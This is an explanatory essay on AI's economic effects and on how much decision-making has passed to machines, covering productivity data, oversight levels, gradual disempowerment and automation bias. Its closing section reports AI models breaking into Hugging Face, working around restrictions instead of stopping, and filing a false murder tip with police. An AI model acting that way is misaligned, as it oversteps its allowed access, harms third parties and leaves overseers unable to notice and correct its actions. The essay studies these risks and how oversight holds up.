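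Furman had earlier estimated that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of growth in the first half of 2025, as The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reported. The new figure is much smaller partly because it subtracts imports and allows for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment. Both figures measure the effect of spending on AI, and any building project of the same size, with as many imported parts, might have had about the same effect.

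A take-off would also require machines to produce more, and Furman calls the signs of this "debatable and not large". Economists disagree about how fast productivity grew in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that output per hour rose by about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase". The Nightly's article puts growth at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. The two estimates differ by more than AI's total contribution since 2019, which Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 was perhaps half a percentage point.

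Productivity growth picked up in recent years, but Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the improvement mostly reflects causes that came before generative AI. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points to the burst of new businesses and job changes as the pandemic eased. AI may have started to help since then. American executives think it has, but Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that the measured gains at their companies were smaller than the executives perceived.

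There is no sign of mass unemployment. HRD America reported that 4.0% of American workers were unemployed in November 2026. This is weaker evidence against a take-off than it seems, since displaced workers can find other jobs, as the programmers who became nurses did. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is more informative. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Chatbots should replace people who answer customers' questions before most other workers, so such a small fall in nearly three years suggests that replacement has been slow even there.

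Young workers may have been affected more. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others which found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI, so something else, such as weaker demand, may explain part of the decline.

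AI models can score well on tests yet have little effect on the economy if the tests leave out much of what workers do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on these benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore tested models on work that its own staff do regularly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and the best two earned 65% of the available marks.

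The November results included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the organisation's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. These results come from one small research organisation and may not hold across the economy. Work that falls short of its standard can still save a person time, but an employer still needs someone to find and fix the remaining faults.

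### Would a take-off look like this at first?

Optimists can reply that a transformation would look small until shortly before it became enormous. Brynjolfsson and others describe a "J-curve", in which productivity dips before it rises because companies first spend time and money retraining people and reorganising work, and get little extra output until they have finished. Furman sees signs of this. He told Yicai that some companies are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, and that most don't yet use it on a large scale. He thought perhaps 10% had already made big gains. He is optimistic about the rest, but expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

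The reply is mathematically sound. Suppose AI has raised output by 0.5% so far, in line with Furman's estimate. The table shows how much it would add in later years if its contribution doubled every year, and if it doubled every four years.

| Year | Doubling every year | Doubling every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2028 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 2030 | 8% | 1% |
| 2032 | 32% | 1.4% |

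In 2028, the two cases differ by only 1.3% of output, which economists would have trouble detecting, since they still can't agree on productivity growth in 2025. By 2030 the difference would be 7%, which would be obvious. The small effects of 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a take-off. They aren't evidence for one either, because nearly every technology whose effects stayed modest also began with small ones, so an optimist who relies on the lag needs to say when it will end.

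GDP will be a poor guide to AI's economic effect for the next few years because the construction boom distorts it. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, which would raise growth even if nobody used them productively. If the boom collapsed instead, growth in Furman's model would fall by about half a percentage point the following year, whatever AI could do by then. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest comparing productivity growth in industries heavily exposed to AI, such as finance and information, with that in industries that are not, such as construction. A widening gap would be early evidence that AI was having an effect. As of July, they saw little change in the pattern.

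The following observations would distinguish slow spread from a delayed take-off. The thresholds are judgement calls, but the 2030 figures roughly match the two cases above.

| By the end of | Slow spread | Delayed take-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Productivity in heavily exposed industries grows only slightly faster than before | Those industries pull far ahead of the rest, and workers' share of the cost of electronics starts to fall quickly |
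| 2030 | Productivity growth averages less than 3% a year over 2028–30 | It averages about 4% or more and is still rising |
| 2035 | GDP grows by less than 4% a year | GDP grows by more than 10% a year, mostly outside the building of data centres |

Results in between would not settle the question. Growth of 6% in 2035, for instance, would be faster than most economists expect but still far from a singularity.

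Slow growth would count against the optimists' economics only if AI had become good enough to do the work. If models still fail tests like Epoch AI's in 2030, slow growth will show mainly that AI was less capable than its benchmark scores suggested. But if they pass such tests in most occupations by 2030, robots can do most physical jobs, and GDP is still growing by less than 4% in 2035, then the economists will have been right that bottlenecks can keep even a singularity in AI research from causing one in the economy.

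## How much decision-making has passed to machines?

Machines could take over decisions without a jump in GDP, because an office can let software make its decisions and produce no more than before. Musk thinks it unlikely that people will still be in control in ten years, and Sutton expects the most intelligent things to gain power eventually. Looking at what people can still do about each decision a machine makes helps show how far this has already gone.

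### A scale of delegation

| Level | What the machine does | What people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends | Decide and act for themselves | A satnav suggests a route |
| Approval | Prepares an action and waits | Accept or reject each action | A banking app fills in a payment and asks the customer to confirm it |
| Supervision | Acts by itself | Watch, and stop or correct it | A car steers while the driver keeps an eye on the road |
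| No veto | Acts by itself | Nothing that works in practice | An imagined power grid that nobody could run without its AI |

At the first three levels, people delegate decisions, while at "no veto" they transfer authority. People who design oversight use a similar scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews the overall results. A person over the loop is still supervising if the review can change something, but has no veto if it can't.

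People can keep their authority over a machine even when they can't overrule its individual decisions. An airbag goes off too fast for the driver to stop it, but carmakers can redesign airbags and governments can change the rules for them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly defines humanity's permanent disempowerment as losing influence over important decisions with no realistic way to get it back. Depending on machines, or handing them a task for a while, doesn't meet that definition.

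*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews three ways people could lose power to AI, which Bales described in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Domination would look like a revolt, but the other two could happen while every machine did what its owner asked.

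### How people could lose control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people fairly well partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they depend on people. They need workers to keep the economy going, taxpayers to fund them, and enough consent that soldiers and officials carry out their orders. This gives ordinary people influence beyond elections and laws, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse orders to shoot.

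Advanced AI could remove all of these needs. A strike would achieve nothing if machines did the work. The government could raise its money from the few companies that owned the machines, and automated police would not refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose rulers have less need to keep their citizens educated, prosperous or content because they can live on income from oil or some other resource.

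Competition can lead companies and states to hand decisions to machines even if nobody wants that outcome. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that the first organisations to rely on AI become more successful, which encourages others to do the same. Later, a board might try to overrule its AI's strategy and watch the share price collapse because the AI was better at strategy. The directors would keep the legal right to overrule it, but using that right would cost so much that they might stop.

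Each loss could also worsen the others. People without wages have less money to spend on politics, and a government that depends on AI companies has less reason to protect wages. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of a growing economy and may live better than they do now, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need.

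Tom Davidson, who also worked on the estimates of a software intelligence explosion, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the machines. If AI does all the work without wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax most of the money and give it to citizens. Politicians and executives will want to keep their formal powers, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Davidson therefore expects a small group of people to end up with power. He thinks all humans could lose power even if AI systems had the right goals, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

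This argument is persuasive about who would do best, but it is little comfort to everyone else. Most people own too little to live on, so they would rely on the state to tax the owners. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on benefits or dividends has no other income if those stop. Ordinary people would depend on the law more than ever, at a time when the government no longer needed them.

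People can also keep legal control of something after they lose real control of it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how much it collects or where the money goes. Parliament took that power over centuries from monarchs who noticed and resisted, and it fought a civil war and executed a king in the process. Voters and owners might also notice and resist if machines began to take control from them.

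Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving such fights out. He says that in their scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements for and against AI, and countries that adopt it at different speeds. He also thinks a "social singularity" may occur, a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. The support for the Statement on Superintelligence suggests that he is right to expect opposition, though it may fail or come too late.

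Governments still need people. The United States government gets more than three-quarters of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. A sustained fall in the share from wages would be an early sign that Kulveit and colleagues were right.

### What users let agents do

Software developers have delegated more to AI agents than most other workers have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes figures on Claude Code, a tool that writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. At the time, it asked for permission before each action unless the user had told it not to. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%.

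Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude stops or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to supervising the work. This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But experienced users may not have been watching during the turns they didn't interrupt.

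The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. The length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so growing trust probably explains part of the increase.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude classified the actions itself, from records that don't show whether anyone checked the work later.

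Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives some indirect evidence of whether users read permission requests before approving them, which nobody can observe directly. Users approved 97% of requests, but this proves little by itself because most of the commands were probably harmless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed for tasks, so they could be critical when there was something substantial to judge. A quarter of sessions began with permission requests switched off.

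For a better test, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

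The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through, so using the testers as well as the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were working in a practice environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the result to justify making the automated checker the default. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But he noted that the checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

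Since August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have by default had users supervise the machine instead of approving its actions, which another machine checks first. This is still delegation, because a user can return to manual approval with a couple of keystrokes. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, but they can follow that advice only if they notice when the stakes are high.

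### Accepting wrong advice

A machine that only advises people can end up making the decisions if they always follow its advice. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it "automation bias".

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, but that might lead doctors to trust it even more.

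*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that future army officers were better than the public at judging when to trust an algorithm. The researchers asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and 702 members of the public in nine countries, to identify a military target. The participants then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets may have done better because of their training, but can't prove it.

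Both groups had to give an answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it blindly. The cadets were also taking a survey for a little course credit, not making decisions in combat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

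Too little trust in machines can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected its output.

A human check therefore makes decisions more accurate only if it prevents more mistakes than it causes. Suppose a machine is wrong in a fraction e of cases. Its supervisor catches a fraction c of those errors, but also overturns a fraction f of the correct decisions. The final error rate is:

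e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If the supervisor catches half of a machine's errors and overturns 2% of its correct decisions, supervision cuts a 10% error rate to 6.8% but raises a 1% error rate to about 2.5%.

An employer who looks only at error rates will therefore remove the supervisor once the machine is good enough. Supervisors may also become less effective as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. But an average error rate gives little weight to rare disasters, and it isn't enough to determine who should have final authority.

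People also take personal decisions to chatbots. This may often help, and 58% of LEAP's experts expect AI to improve people's difficult decisions, compared with 37% of the public. To find conversations in which it could do harm, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for users who might come away with false beliefs, or who let Claude make moral judgements or value-laden decisions for them.

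The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, then immediately returned for the next one.

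Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Some people who had sent messages Claude had written regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always go back and tell it. At 0.018%, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have 18,000 such cases a day.

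Users rated the risky conversations higher than average. A company that trains its models to please users might therefore make users more dependent on them without intending to. When the paper came out, two of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team had reasons both to understate and to overstate the risk.

These users could still ignore Claude. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't necessarily mean losing control, and give the example of people who use satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars.

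### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and take charge of awarding public contracts. He said this would end corruption in government tenders. The announcement, taken literally, would have made Diella the clearest case yet of a machine holding public office.

Diella is not legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to stand for parliament, which only adult citizens can do. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and opposition politicians called even this unconstitutional. If Diella chose a corrupt bidder, Rama would have to answer for it, and he could switch the system off.

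On paper, then, Diella can at most make decisions under supervision. Its actual power depends on whether officials check its choices and whether a losing bidder can get a person to reconsider. The government didn't explain either when it announced the appointment. If officials approved every recommendation without reading it, they would have little control in practice.

The tenders could still be corrupt even though Diella can't be bribed, because people choose the system's criteria, supply its data and maintain its software. A dishonest company could try to bribe one of those people, who might be harder for the public to identify than a minister.

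### Who decides in war

Armed forces use AI to prepare decisions about whom to attack. Kahn and colleagues describe the American military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Before 2026, a unit of 20 people using it performed about as well as an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

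Commanders still make the decision, so this counts as advice or approval. But if 20 people do the work of 2,000, each target gets about a hundredth of the human attention. Anthropic's testers grew careless after 50 requests. Officers have better training and far more reason to take care, but Kahn and colleagues note there is little evidence on how militaries behave when using such systems.

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides where and when to activate one exercises some judgement, but not about each target. Senior officials must review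 most new weapons of this kind.

Autonomous weapons were one cause of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he didn't reject them on principle. Anthropic sued after the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

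The two sides disagreed about whether a private company or an elected government should set the limits, but neither wanted machines to have the final say. This fits Davidson's prediction of a power struggle among a few people better than it fits a gradual loss of power by everyone.

The United States and China have both endorsed human control in very general terms. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to China's account of talks between Trump and Xi in November 2026, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary's unwritten version is just as vague. Under it, humans must always be involved in military decisions, which could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer switches on a weapon and leaves it to run unattended.

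### Rules that keep people in charge

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions cover some contracts, decisions authorised by law, and people who have given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in.

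A lender might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve every score the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The court considered who really makes the decision, which is also the difference between delegating a task and transferring authority.

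Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems that screen job applicants or assess claims for welfare benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Companies must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

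The power to stop a machine doesn't help if people are afraid to use it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, overseers need training that includes cases in which the machine is wrong, and must know that overruling it won't harm their careers. Even an employee with full legal power to disagree with the machine may have a good reason not to if their manager counts completed cases per hour.

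Microsoft has drafted rules for its AI models that rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal. The draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so it is evidence of what the company wants rather than of how its models behave. The company intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

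### Disobedience and authority

In several incidents in 2026, other companies' models fell far short of that standard. In one, two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Microsoft's draft forbids. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

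These models disobeyed people but had no authority over them. Nobody had to obey the models, and the companies could shut them down. A disobedient model could gain lasting power if it reached computers that its makers couldn't switch off, or took control of something that people couldn't do without, but the companies reported no such cases.

A machine can also gain authority without disobeying. Suppose a country's tax office comes to rely on software that calculates every bill exactly as the law requires, until nobody on the staff can check a bill or send one out by hand. The office can then no longer overrule the software in practice. Training models to obey doesn't prevent this, because people can lose the ability to do without a machine that obeys them.

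Disobedience still weakens control, because people can't overrule an action they haven't noticed. In one of Anthropic's cases, a small Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But Fortune reported that Anthropic took two months to detect the action and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had the right and the technical means to stop the model throughout, but for much of that time it didn't know about the tip.
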